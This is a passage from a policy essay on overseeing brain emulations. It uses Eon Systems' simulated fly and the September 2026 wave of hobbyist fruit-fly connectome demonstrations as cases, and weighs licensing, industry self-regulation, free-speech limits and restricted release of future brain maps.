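Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more cautious account, explaining that most of the parts already existed.

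| Part | Where it came from | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Brain model with about 140,000 neurons | The 2024 fly-brain model | Turned taste and touch signals into activity in a few output neurons |
| Model of the visual system | Another research group's 2024 paper | Very little, since it hardly affected behaviour |
| Body with 87 joints | NeuroMechFly, which its makers built from an X-ray scan of a real fly | Walked and groomed, using controllers trained to imitate flies |
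| Link between brain and body | Eon | Passed signals in both directions |

Eon's software alternates between simulating the brain and simulating the body. When virtual dust lands on an antenna, for example, the software activates the matching touch neurons and calculates the brain's response over 15 milliseconds. It then reads a few descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and uses the body's controllers to produce grooming movements. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

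A real fly has over a thousand descending neurons, and its nerve cord converts their signals into leg movements. Eon Systems used only a handful of these neurons and left out the nerve cord, which Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly includes. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect outputs such as turning speed. The model also largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning. Eon discloses these limits and warns against treating its simulated fly as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

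The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that when the company announced its fly, it had released the code for the brain model but not for the link to the body, which was the only new part. The company's figures were also hard to check. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly but didn't explain what he had measured. Wright's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* reports Eon's claim of a 95% match with the firing of real neurons, whereas Futurism applies the 95% figure to the 2024 model's predictions of movement.

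### What neuroscientists disputed

The main objection was that most of the fly's behaviour came from the body's controllers. These could already produce walking and grooming, so almost any signal that switched them on at the right moment would have made the fly look convincing. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

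Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues tested a version of this objection. They connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to adjust the connection. The simulated body walked, even though the nervous system controlling it was modelled on a worm's. The eLife review of their paper, *The digital sphinx*, describes its main purpose as dispelling Eon's "grandiose claims".

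The experiment shows that realistic walking is poor evidence of a realistic brain. It does not show that Eon's brain model contributes nothing, because Brunton's team trained its link between brain and body, while Eon says it chose its mappings by hand. Srinivas Turaga, a group leader at Janelia, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that, without the details of Eon's method, nobody could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. A control like Minnick and colleagues' shuffled wiring could have tested this.

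Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) argues that an emulation should have to match the activity inside a living brain, for example in the circuit that works as a fly's compass, and not merely reach the food. The foundation also wanted Eon to submit its claim to a journal, with open code and data. It wants brain emulation to succeed, so its criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the idea.

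Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the fly was not "a full blown copy", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. According to TechYes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Andregg accepted that the fly was an imperfect replica but stood by his claim, arguing that uploading comes in degrees.

The critics have the stronger argument, but a reviewer would have to distrust modest claims as much as bold ones. A start-up that is raising money benefits if people think its model is faithful to the animal. If it needed a licence for any faithful model, it would have a reason to call the model a crude approximation. The reviewer would need test results from the company whichever claim it made.

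### A promise to care for the fly

Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give it "a rich environment, not just a test box". He added that people who build this technology have to care about the beings they create. He later told a reporter that the group thought the fly was "conscious in a limited sense", according to TechYes.

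Most companies make no such claim about their software. There is no sign that Eon has mistreated the fly, but it does not appear to have published an ethics policy or asked anyone outside the company to review the work. The framework it is drafting concerns how closely emulations match the original. This could help a reviewer decide which animal a model corresponds to, but would not settle how people may treat the model.

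Eon has access to good advice, but the advisers and audiences who can raise concerns cannot stop a run. Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* lists Anders Sandberg, who proposed the principle of analogy, among the company's advisers. Andregg has also taken questions in public, at a talk hosted by Mox, a San Francisco venue. The head of Sentient Futures, one of the event's supporters, introduced him.

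Under the principle of analogy, emulating a fly requires few formalities, so the lack of review has probably done no harm so far. Eon can already activate its brain model's bitter-taste neurons, and it has found that an approaching threat activates neurons involved in escape. The same kinds of input would matter much more in an emulated mouse.

### Money and mice

Eon hopes to emulate a mouse brain within two years. In a post quoted by Futurism, Wissner-Gross wrote that if a simulated fly can sense and act, emulating a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind".

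However, the imaging would take 100 microscope-years by the 2023 Wellcome estimate that Schons cites, or two years with 50 electron microscopes. Eon may avoid some of this work because it plans to use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue to make details easier to see. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, also expects AI to make checking brain maps a thousand times cheaper. But by Wellcome's lowest estimate, the imaging alone would still cost over fifty times the $3.5 million that Eon raised in its first major investment round.

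A start-up like this must keep raising money, and each investor could refuse to invest until an independent committee had approved the project. A scientific society could write a standard contract clause requiring this approval. This would be easy to try, and investors who feared a scandal might welcome it.

Investors would make poor reviewers, though, so somebody else needs to check the company's science. The announcement from Untapped Ventures refers to the recent completion of a mouse brain map, but no complete map exists. It also calls the worm the only animal with a complete connectome, although it credits Shiu with the first upload of a fruit fly. It doesn't mention the welfare of an emulation.

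The mouse project also needs live animals. Startbase's *Neuroscience & AI* reports that the team is recording activity in living tissue as well as collecting wiring data. Animal research rules could therefore allow early oversight of the project, but that oversight would be weak in the United States. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research, and the federal policy that covers all live vertebrates applies to work with public health funding. Federal law would therefore not require a privately funded company to consult a committee before recording from mice, though a university partner or an accreditation scheme might.

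### What a society could withhold

Scientists could refuse to collaborate. Eon approached Brunton and her colleague John Tuthill in early 2025, but nothing came of it, according to The Transmitter. Eon still finished its fly, because other researchers had published the parts it needed. A refusal would matter more for a mouse project if the scientists who refused had recordings or techniques that the company could not buy elsewhere.

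Data licences could work in a similar way. Whoever pays for the first mouse connectome could release it only to teams that promise to obtain approval before running a whole-brain model. A company that broke the promise would risk being sued and losing access to later versions. But a licence covers only the data it comes with, and Eon wants to make its own map. The owner of a public map would also have to notice the breach and be willing to pay for a lawsuit.

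Recruitment may be a better source of pressure. In such a small field, a start-up cannot easily replace a senior scientist who refuses to join unless it has an ethics committee. A society could ask its members to insist on one, but it could not stop those who ignored the request from working, because neuroscientists, unlike doctors, don't need a licence to practise. In the United States, the society would also need to be careful about organising a boycott, which can break competition law if the members are the company's rivals.

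Conferences still have some influence. Eon presented a poster on its virtual fly at the 2025 meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, so it evidently valued that audience. The society could require an approval number for future posters, but a company could avoid that requirement by posting videos instead.

Public criticism has had mixed results. Reporters got explanations and a concession from Shiu, but no retraction from Andregg. Most of the criticism was about exaggeration rather than what might happen to the fly, and a company can most easily satisfy such critics by making smaller claims. If a future company had a mouse model that really might suffer, the same pressure could lead it to say less about that possibility.

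Each of these measures has some use, and together they might be enough for a start-up that needs money, staff and goodwill. They would have much less effect on a large company that already has all three, or on a start-up whose investors share its impatience.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry's trade association in the United States adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members agreed to follow codes on pollution, accidents and other hazards. For more than a decade, the programme did not require an outside auditor to certify that they did.

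King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the US government's inventory of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 facilities, allowing for differences in size and type of business. Members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

The comparison is hard to interpret because companies chose whether to join, and the members might have been the ones that found pollution hardest to reduce. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16%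 compared with similar plants outside the programme.

That estimate depends on how well the statistical method corrected for differences between companies, and the plants reported their own emissions. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that the promise to pollute less had worked.

The same two economists got a very different result for safety. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, also from 2013, they estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. This is probably because an explosion injures a company's own workers, stops production and gets into the news, so the company has good reasons to take advice on preventing one. Pollution mostly harms other people, often so slowly that nobody can tell which plant was responsible.

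A company would have less reason to prevent suffering in an emulation than to prevent an explosion, because the suffering would not stop work and nobody outside would see it. A voluntary code might stop the company from carelessly losing an expensive model, which it wants to avoid anyway. The code would be less reliable where treating the emulation well meant giving up a useful experiment.

The American trade association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s, after the period these studies cover, so the studies cannot show whether auditors would have made members pollute less. The auditors certify a company's management system, which is easier to inspect than its effect on the neighbours. An emulation code could have a similar weakness if auditors checked that a company had a welfare policy but did not inspect what it ran.

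### Promises by AI companies

AI developers have a more recent record of voluntary commitments, although these concern human safety, not the welfare of emulations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

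A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But any company in a race can make that argument, including a start-up that has promised not to run its emulated mouse until a committee agrees. If such a promise lapses when a competitor gets close, it is weakest when the company is under most pressure to hurry.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These are sensible measures, and a small emulation company could copy them. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois, by contrast, has a law that requires audits, so a company the law covers cannot avoid one by changing its own policy.

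However, an audit finds violations only after they happen. If a company breaks its rules in the autumn, an auditor might not report it until the spring, by which time an emulation could have run thousands of times.

### What the licence would cover

A licensing law for companies could attach the licence to the firm, the building or the project.

Licensing the firm would be simplest. Eon would apply once, show that it had competent staff and an ethics committee, and then change its models as often as it liked. Birch proposes this kind of licence for companies that risk creating sentient software. A regulator could refuse a firm that had lied. But it might approve Eon on the evidence of its fly emulation and never review its plan to emulate a mouse.

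Licensing a building suits embryo research, because inspectors can visit the incubators and the freezer. A building licence for emulation would cover the microscopes and any animal rooms, but the company could run the finished model on rented computers in another state. A project licence would apply wherever the model ran, and would also require the company to submit its plan for the mouse.

A project licence is therefore the best of the three, with one named person at the company responsible for it. The law should cover anyone who starts a run or pays for one, so a company cannot avoid it by hiring a contractor.

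Eon's current fly model probably would not need a licence under the review triggers already suggested for brain models. A fly is not a vertebrate, and Andregg says his model cannot change its connections with experience, so it could not learn to avoid a simulated injury. The company could report its fly models without seeking approval. The mouse model would need approval before its first whole-brain run. If Eon added the circuits for injury to its fly model, it would have to return for review before then.

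#### Secrecy and inspection

A start-up will not want rivals to read its code, and in such a small field the best-qualified reviewers may work for rivals. Medicines regulators manage a similar problem, since drug companies give them a great deal of confidential information about products that competitors would like to copy. An emulation regulator could protect a start-up's code by using a few reviewers with no stake in the field, backed by a criminal penalty for leaks. The company could keep its method secret from the public, but would have to publish which animal it was emulating, the purpose of the project and the conditions of the licence.

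Inspectors also need to know which version of a model a company ran. When the regulator approves a model, the company could deposit a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files. The code changes if anyone alters a line. An inspector could later recalculate the fingerprint on the company's machines. If someone had reconnected the injury input, the codes would not match.

This would not reveal a second copy on a computer the inspector didn't know about. For a large model, the regulator could check bills for rented computing time instead of a supercomputing centre's records, but for a fly-sized one it would have to rely on employees willing to report a breach.

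Employees at a start-up often own shares in it, so reporting the company could lose them money as well as their jobs. The law should protect them from dismissal and override any confidentiality agreement that prevents them from contacting the regulator. It should also require the named person to log every run, because investigators would then have a specific offence to prove if the log were false.

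#### The burden on a small firm

A company with $3.5 million could easily afford a fee like the HFEA's, but delay could be more expensive, because a start-up must pay its staff while it waits. The HFEA's four-month target is a sixth of the two years that Eon has allowed for the mouse.

Most of that wait need not delay the company, though, because mapping a mouse brain would take far longer, and the company could apply during the mapping, once it knew what it wanted to run. The regulator could give a provisional answer before the company bought computing time. It would still need to see test results before the first full run, but it could set itself a deadline of a few weeks to review them.

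Later changes are the main difficulty, because a start-up may alter its model every day and no committee can approve each edit. The licence should require permission only for changes that might affect welfare, such as connecting a new source of unpleasant input, running the emulation for longer or making more copies. The company could make other changes freely, such as speeding up the program or fixing a fault, and would record them in the log.

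The involvement of companies is another reason to fund the regulator with public money. High fees would favour the biggest firms, which can also afford lawyers to contest a refusal. The fees would give small firms a stronger reason to move abroad, as one embryo-editing company has reportedly considered doing.

### Laws that declare AI non-sentient

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognizing artificial intelligence as a legal person. These laws probably do not prevent either state from protecting an emulated mouse. Both also deny legal personhood to nonhuman animals, yet both states still punish cruelty to animals, which shows that a legislature can restrict what people do to a creature without giving the creature rights of its own.

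A declaration about sentience would be harder to work around. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law, and Missouri legislators proposed something similar. The Ohio bill defined AI broadly enough to include software that simulates humanlike abilities such as learning. An emulated mouse that learned to navigate a maze might fall within this definition, even though its makers copied an animal rather than building an AI system in the usual sense.

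The sponsors of bills like these understandably want to stop companies from blaming a program for harm that the company caused, and to keep software from owning property or marrying. They could achieve all of that without saying anything about suffering. Legislators could add a one-sentence exemption for laws on the treatment of brain emulations and still preserve the bills' main purpose.

Without an exemption, a company could argue that an official who restricted a run to prevent suffering was acting on a ground that state law rejects. The argument would be strongest against an agency using its existing powers. A later statute or a valid federal law could override the declaration.

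A licensing statute could also avoid the argument by basing the requirement on what a model is meant to reproduce. A company would then need a licence whether or not anybody thought the model could feel. But legislators who had recently declared all software non-sentient might be reluctant to vote for such a statute.

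## Open-source communities: the fruit-fly connectome of September 2026

Someone at home with a laptop and a downloaded connectome doesn't have to persuade anybody, whereas a start-up needs investors and staff, who might ask whether anyone has reviewed its work. In September 2026, people working this way made simulated fruit flies play Doom, park cars and trade bitcoin. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the blogger Matt Webb (2026) says there were hundreds of these demonstrations.

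### The map and its terms

The map they used covers one male fly's brain and nerve cord. Janelia, Google Research, the University of Cambridge and Britain's MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology produced it. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue. People then spent about 44 person-years correcting the software's tracing. The map has 166,691 neurons, of which 166,391 form a network with 25.6 million connections.

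Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) quotes a much larger figure from Google, 125 million "synaptic connections". The smaller figure counts pairs of neurons in which one signals to the other, while Google's counts individual synapses, and a pair can share several. The software found 312 million contacts and could trace both ends of 40.1% of them to finished neurons, which gives 125 million, or about five per pair. The other 60% have at least one end on a fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron, so even this very good map is incomplete.

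Janelia's *Download the dataset* offers the whole map in bulk under CC-BY, a licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell the data if they give credit. The page sets no other conditions on the bulk files, even for running them as a model, though users need an account to query the map online. The owner of CC-BY data can't withdraw the licence from people who keep to its terms.

Janelia's *Release notes* date the first public version of the connectome to 5 October 2025 and the finished version to 8 June 2026. Most press reports give 3 September 2026, when *Cell* published the final paper, Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). The data had therefore been public for eleven months before hobbyists noticed them. In Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker, is there anything fruit fly brain can't do?*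 (2026), Arie Matsliah, a Princeton scientist, points to AI coding tools that can now build a simulation from a few prompts. Nelson Spruston, Janelia's executive director, told the same reporter that he "certainly did not imagine this kind of application", and a committee reviewing the release in 2025 would probably not have imagined it either.

### What the demonstrations ran

Doomfly, by the software engineer Alex Wormuth, is one of the better documented projects. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* ("A fruit fly has learned to play Doom") explains that the program turns each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's light-sensing neurons. It then reads the activity of other neurons as commands to move, turn or shoot. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of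 almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre.

Wormuth says he has no evidence that the model is learning to survive longer, and an earlier version did not form a conditioned reflex in his tests. Business Standard describes the dopamine signal differently, as a reward for killing an enemy. A reviewer would have to read the code to know whether the program rewarded or punished the model.

Doomfly, which Wormuth made as a joke about an old computer game, comes closer to needing review than Eon's fly did. One trigger suggested earlier for reviewing brain models was learning to avoid a simulated injury. Eon's model couldn't learn, but Wormuth's has a damage signal and connections that change. If a later version passed his tests, it would meet that trigger.

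CzechCrunch's *Internet ovládla digitální moucha* ("A digital fly has taken over the internet") credits Evan Sinclair Smith, a student at Georgia Tech, with starting the craze. He connected the map to Minecraft with the help of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. His fly looked for food, reacted to light and dodged players who tried to kill it. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026) ("Of course they've already connected a fruit fly's brain to Doom") lists attacks among the events that the Minecraft simulation feeds into the network.

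Other projects contained much less of a fly. A Czech brewery's website lets visitors watch a simulated fly make beer in a simplified brewhouse, using part of the map with 393 nodes and 472 links. The fly made a lager in five of six attempts but has never made a pale ale. *A real fly brain · in your browser · no install* uses older maps and joins a female fly's brain to a male fly's nerve cord by matching the names of their neurons, so it is hard to say which animal the model corresponds to.

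Mineault argues that nobody has uploaded a fly, based on what these programs compute. Most of the programs whose code he could find do not carry a signal all the way from the senses to the muscles. The Beat Saber fly, which drew about 22 million views in two days, is so heavily trained on one song that it barely uses its eyes. In other projects, the developer trains a flexible program on top of the connectome, or trains the connectome itself, until the behaviour appears, so the wiring has little to do with the result.

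This is a strong argument against calling the model an upload, since a model that doesn't use its visual input isn't doing what a fly does. On consciousness, it mainly removes the evidence viewers thought they had seen, such as a fly that seemed to enjoy a game. The argument will also weaken as models improve. Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly already finds odours with wiring that nobody trained, and people who could get a simulated fly playing Doom after three days' work will presumably copy better models too.

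### Storing a brain and running it

To store the wiring, a program needs three numbers for each connection: the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and the number of contacts between them. At four bytes a number, each connection takes 12 bytes, and 25.6 million connections take 307 MB. The microscope images behind the map contain 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) at one byte each, which makes them about half a million times larger.

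Janelia's file is 1.1 GB because it includes every fragment that has a synapse. Hobbyists' files can be much smaller. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a version that drops any connection with fewer than five contacts. It keeps roughly a quarter of the connections but about 70% of the contacts, and compresses to about 23 MB. The file is included in the game add-on, so everyone who installs the add-on gets a copy of the connectome, perhaps unknowingly.

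The same calculation works for other animals, with some assumptions. For a young zebrafish, the table uses 100,000 neurons, each with as many connections as a fly neuron. For a mouse, it uses the 70 million neurons mentioned earlier, each with 2,600 connections, the average number of synapses per neuron in the mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku.

| | Fly (counted) | Young zebrafish (assumed) | Mouse (assumed) |
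|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,391 | 100,000 | 70 million |
| Connections per neuron | 154 | 154 | 2,600 |
| Connections in total | 25.6 million | 15.4 million | 182 billion |
| Storage at 12 bytes each | 307 MB | 185 MB | 2.2 TB |
| Download at 100 megabits a second | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 2 days |

The mouse figure could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but even ten times as many connections would take 22 TB, which would fit on one of the largest hard drives on sale. Once a laboratory had released such a file, anyone could keep a copy.

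Running a model takes more hardware than storing it, though a fly model needs very little. PlayGround.ru says the Minecraft fly runs in real time on a computer with eight or more processor cores. According to CzechCrunch, start-up founder Martin Kozár ran all 166,700 neurons on a laptop to steer a four-legged robot he had built at home. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes a project that continued even though five seconds of simulation took at least ten minutes, 120 times slower than life, and asks readers to donate computing power.

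A mouse brain would be too big for a home computer's memory, so the program would have to read connections from a disk. If each neuron fires once a second on average, the program must read all 182 billion connections for each simulated second. A fast solid-state drive that reads 5 GB a second would need about seven minutes for the reading alone.

At that speed, the 30-day run in the university example would take at least 36 years. But ten minutes of mouse time would take about three days, and someone who wanted to see how the model reacted to an injury could wait that long. The slower speed would not spare the mouse anything, because the model would go through the same steps as on a faster machine.

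A shortage of computing power would therefore limit long runs, large numbers of copies, and simulations with very detailed neurons, like those that needed most of the Fugaku supercomputer. It would not reliably prevent a short run of a simple model.

### What a society could ask of hobbyists

A scientific society would have to reach hobbyists through the places where they get code and data, and through the people who run the most popular projects.

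OpenWorm is an older and more organised example of such a project. Volunteers started it in 2011 to build an open-source simulation of the worm *C. elegans*. In 2014 they raised about $120,000 from the public. The same year, one of the founders connected a model of the worm's connectome to a Lego robot, which stopped when a sensor on its front detected an obstacle. OpenWorm has a foundation and a core team, so a scientific society that wanted it to adopt a rule would know whom to ask. It doesn't appear to have a rule on when a simulation needs ethical review, and it has had little reason to write one because the worm has only 302 neurons.

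Nobody is in charge of the fly simulations. People copied one another's code, and at least one browser fly began as a copy of somebody else's browser worm. A scientific society could still write to the maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project's main version. It might ask them to state which animal the model comes from and which circuits it includes, and to leave out any input that imitates injury. Most people who install a game add-on never change its settings, so the defaults would matter. Anyone who disagreed could make their own version, which no longer takes much programming skill.

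There is some goodwill to build on. Qubit reports that one person felt so sorry for the flies that they built a heaven for them, with flowering meadows and endless fruit trees. Webb thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and says it would be absurd to stop the experiments, but the lack of respect makes him uneasy. He asks what will happen when the connectome comes from a cat if people don't respect a simulated fly. He would like people to start practising small acts of respect and gratitude. Hobbyists are more likely to adopt a custom their friends find appealing than to fill in a form from a society they have never heard of, even if the custom sounds vague compared with a committee's protocol.

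Sites that host code could impose firmer rules. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, removes material that breaks the law or its own policies and responds to copyright complaints, but its policies don't appear to cover simulated animals. Fly64, a project that connects the fly to Super Mario 64, requires users to supply their own copy of the game. Webb remarks that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome. Hobbyists evidently do respect a limit when an owner can take legal action to enforce it.

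Removal works much less well once a project is popular, because when someone deletes a public project on GitHub, other users' copies remain. 404 Media's *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* describes a case with far higher stakes, an AI hacking tool called ARTEX. Its original author may have taken it down, but several other people were still offering it for download. Hosts that wouldn't remove a copied fly model that broke the rules could at least refuse to promote it and keep it out of their search results, so that it attracts fewer imitators.

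### Source code as speech

A legislature could require hobbyists to have a licence. In the United States, two court cases from the 1990s about encryption would be obstacles to a law that required one before they published a model.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. US export rules classed it as a munition, so he needed a government licence to put it online. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one in his favour. The judges held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can express scientific ideas. They found that the export rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion to prevent its publication.

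The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules soon afterwards and the court never decided the question, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computer law. The government would let him export the textbook chapter that contained the code, but not the same code in electronic form. In 2000 another federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said the government can regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2001 a third court used similar reasoning to uphold an order barring a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs.

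A connectome is data rather than source code, but publishing one is surely a form of scientific communication too. A US law that required a committee's approval before anyone could publish a brain map or a modelling program would therefore invite a legal challenge. It would be most vulnerable if it gave officials as much discretion as the encryption rules did. A law about running a model would be easier to defend, because someone who runs an emulated mouse at home isn't communicating anything, and any harm comes from the run. These cases are a further reason to make an emulation statute apply to running a model.

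### Exemptions, and people with no names

The EU's AI Act shows how a modern technology statute treats hobbyists and researchers. It exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and research on any system before it goes on the market. It puts no duties on individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited by the Act, or covered by its rule that people must be told they are dealing with AI.

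An emulation statute should not copy these exemptions, which suit a law that mainly protects people from products. An emulated mouse that can suffer would suffer just as much if the program were free. The research exemption would exempt nearly every university project, and the others would exempt nearly every hobbyist. A company could claim the same treatment by giving away its mouse model under an open-source licence.

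It would be better to exempt certain species than certain users. A regulator could issue a general licence for fly and worm models, which anyone could rely on without applying if they met a few published conditions. England already has similar licences that allow people to control certain wild birds without applying each time. The conditions for flies might require a developer to register before adding an injury circuit and to stop if the model learned to avoid injury. Requiring an individual application for every fly would overwhelm the regulator. Geekweek's *Cyfrowy klon muchy trafił do gier. Internauci tworzą szalone projekty* ("Digital clone of a fly enters games: internet users create crazy projects") reports more than ten thousand downloads a day for FlyWire Codex, which carries the older fly map.

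Even these conditions would be hard to enforce. An official could find most hobbyists in an afternoon, because they generally post videos for people to watch, and Wormuth, Smith and Kozár used their own names. But the press knows the person who made the Beat Saber fly by a username, and someone who expected trouble could post nothing. The law would not reach hobbyists abroad, and would fall mainly on people who were open about harmless projects.

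A regulator could ask a website who a user is, but in many countries it would need a court's help, and judges would probably hesitate to reveal someone's identity over an emulated fly. They might take an emulated mammal more seriously. Even so, a prosecution would come months after the run had ended and would depend on the person having kept the files.

### The next map

Two control points remain that don't depend on watching hobbyists: large computers and the release of new maps.

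Large computers would help mainly with mice and bigger animals. Two or three of the servers that AI companies rent by the thousand could hold the simple mouse network in memory, so a cloud provider that reviewed every job of that size would be reviewing much of its ordinary business. It could instead require customers to declare any model of a whole vertebrate brain, and check that the model had been approved, as a supercomputing centre could. It could close the account of anyone it caught lying.

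The makers of AI coding tools could try something similar. Jessica Paquette, who made the Super Mario program, says GPT-6 Astra produced all of its code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system of adult male fruit fly* and other reports. Such a tool could ask for an approval number before connecting an injury input to an emulated mouse. But people can download coding models and run them privately, so this would only slow down some beginners.

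Neither measure would address the young zebrafish that Janelia is mapping, or the adult *Danionella*, another very small fish, that Business Standard says it is also working on. On the assumptions in the table, a complete wiring map of the young zebrafish would take up less storage space than the fly's, and an ordinary computer could run it. The zebrafish is also a vertebrate, so emulating it should need approval under the triggers suggested earlier. If Janelia publishes the map on the same terms as the fly's, somebody will probably connect it to the video game Doom within a week.

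Before the release, the map's owners control it much as a fertility clinic controls its embryos, but they lose that control with the first unrestricted download. They could let anyone browse the map, look up individual neurons and download single brain regions, but give the complete wiring only to people who applied for it. The US National Institutes of Health already runs a similar system for genetic data from research volunteers. To get data from its archive, dbGaP, researchers must say what they want it for, their institution must sign the request, and a committee decides. An equivalent for the zebrafish could approve most requests within days and require a full review only when someone planned to run the whole brain.

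Restricting access to the map would harm science. Anyone could train to correct the earlier FlyWire map and edit it in real time, according to The Transmitter's *Full connectome of adult fruit fly completed with help from citizen scientists*, and a restricted map would lose some of that help. Outsiders would also find it harder to test bold claims, because a control like Minnick and colleagues' shuffled wiring needs the whole network. AI researchers have begun to use the new map for similar comparisons. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an October preprint in which the fly's wiring beat rewired controls on two artificial tasks, and another study that found no consistent advantage on a third. A committee that knew only neuroscience might have refused both teams access.

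Restricted data can also leak. An approved user could copy the zebrafish file in seconds and share it, and the restriction would then hinder only people who obeyed it. Someone could also rebuild the network by looking up 100,000 neurons one at a time, unless the owners limited searches.

Openness is clearly better for flies, because the scientific gain is large, the risk of suffering seems small, and the files can no longer be withdrawn. The case is less clear for the fish, but lightly restricting access to its complete wiring diagram seems worth trying for the first year or two. Most anatomists would not notice the restriction, and modellers would wait a few days. A leak would end it early, but by then a committee might have seen the first few whole-brain simulations and begun to understand them. The case for restriction is stronger for a mouse, and the data's owners would have years to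 prepare while they imaged the brain.

The decision belongs to the institutions that make the maps and their funders, who can take it without a new law but need to do so before publication. Janelia could have attached conditions to the fly map in October 2025, when few people outside neuroscience had heard of it. By September 2026, it could no longer control how people used the map.
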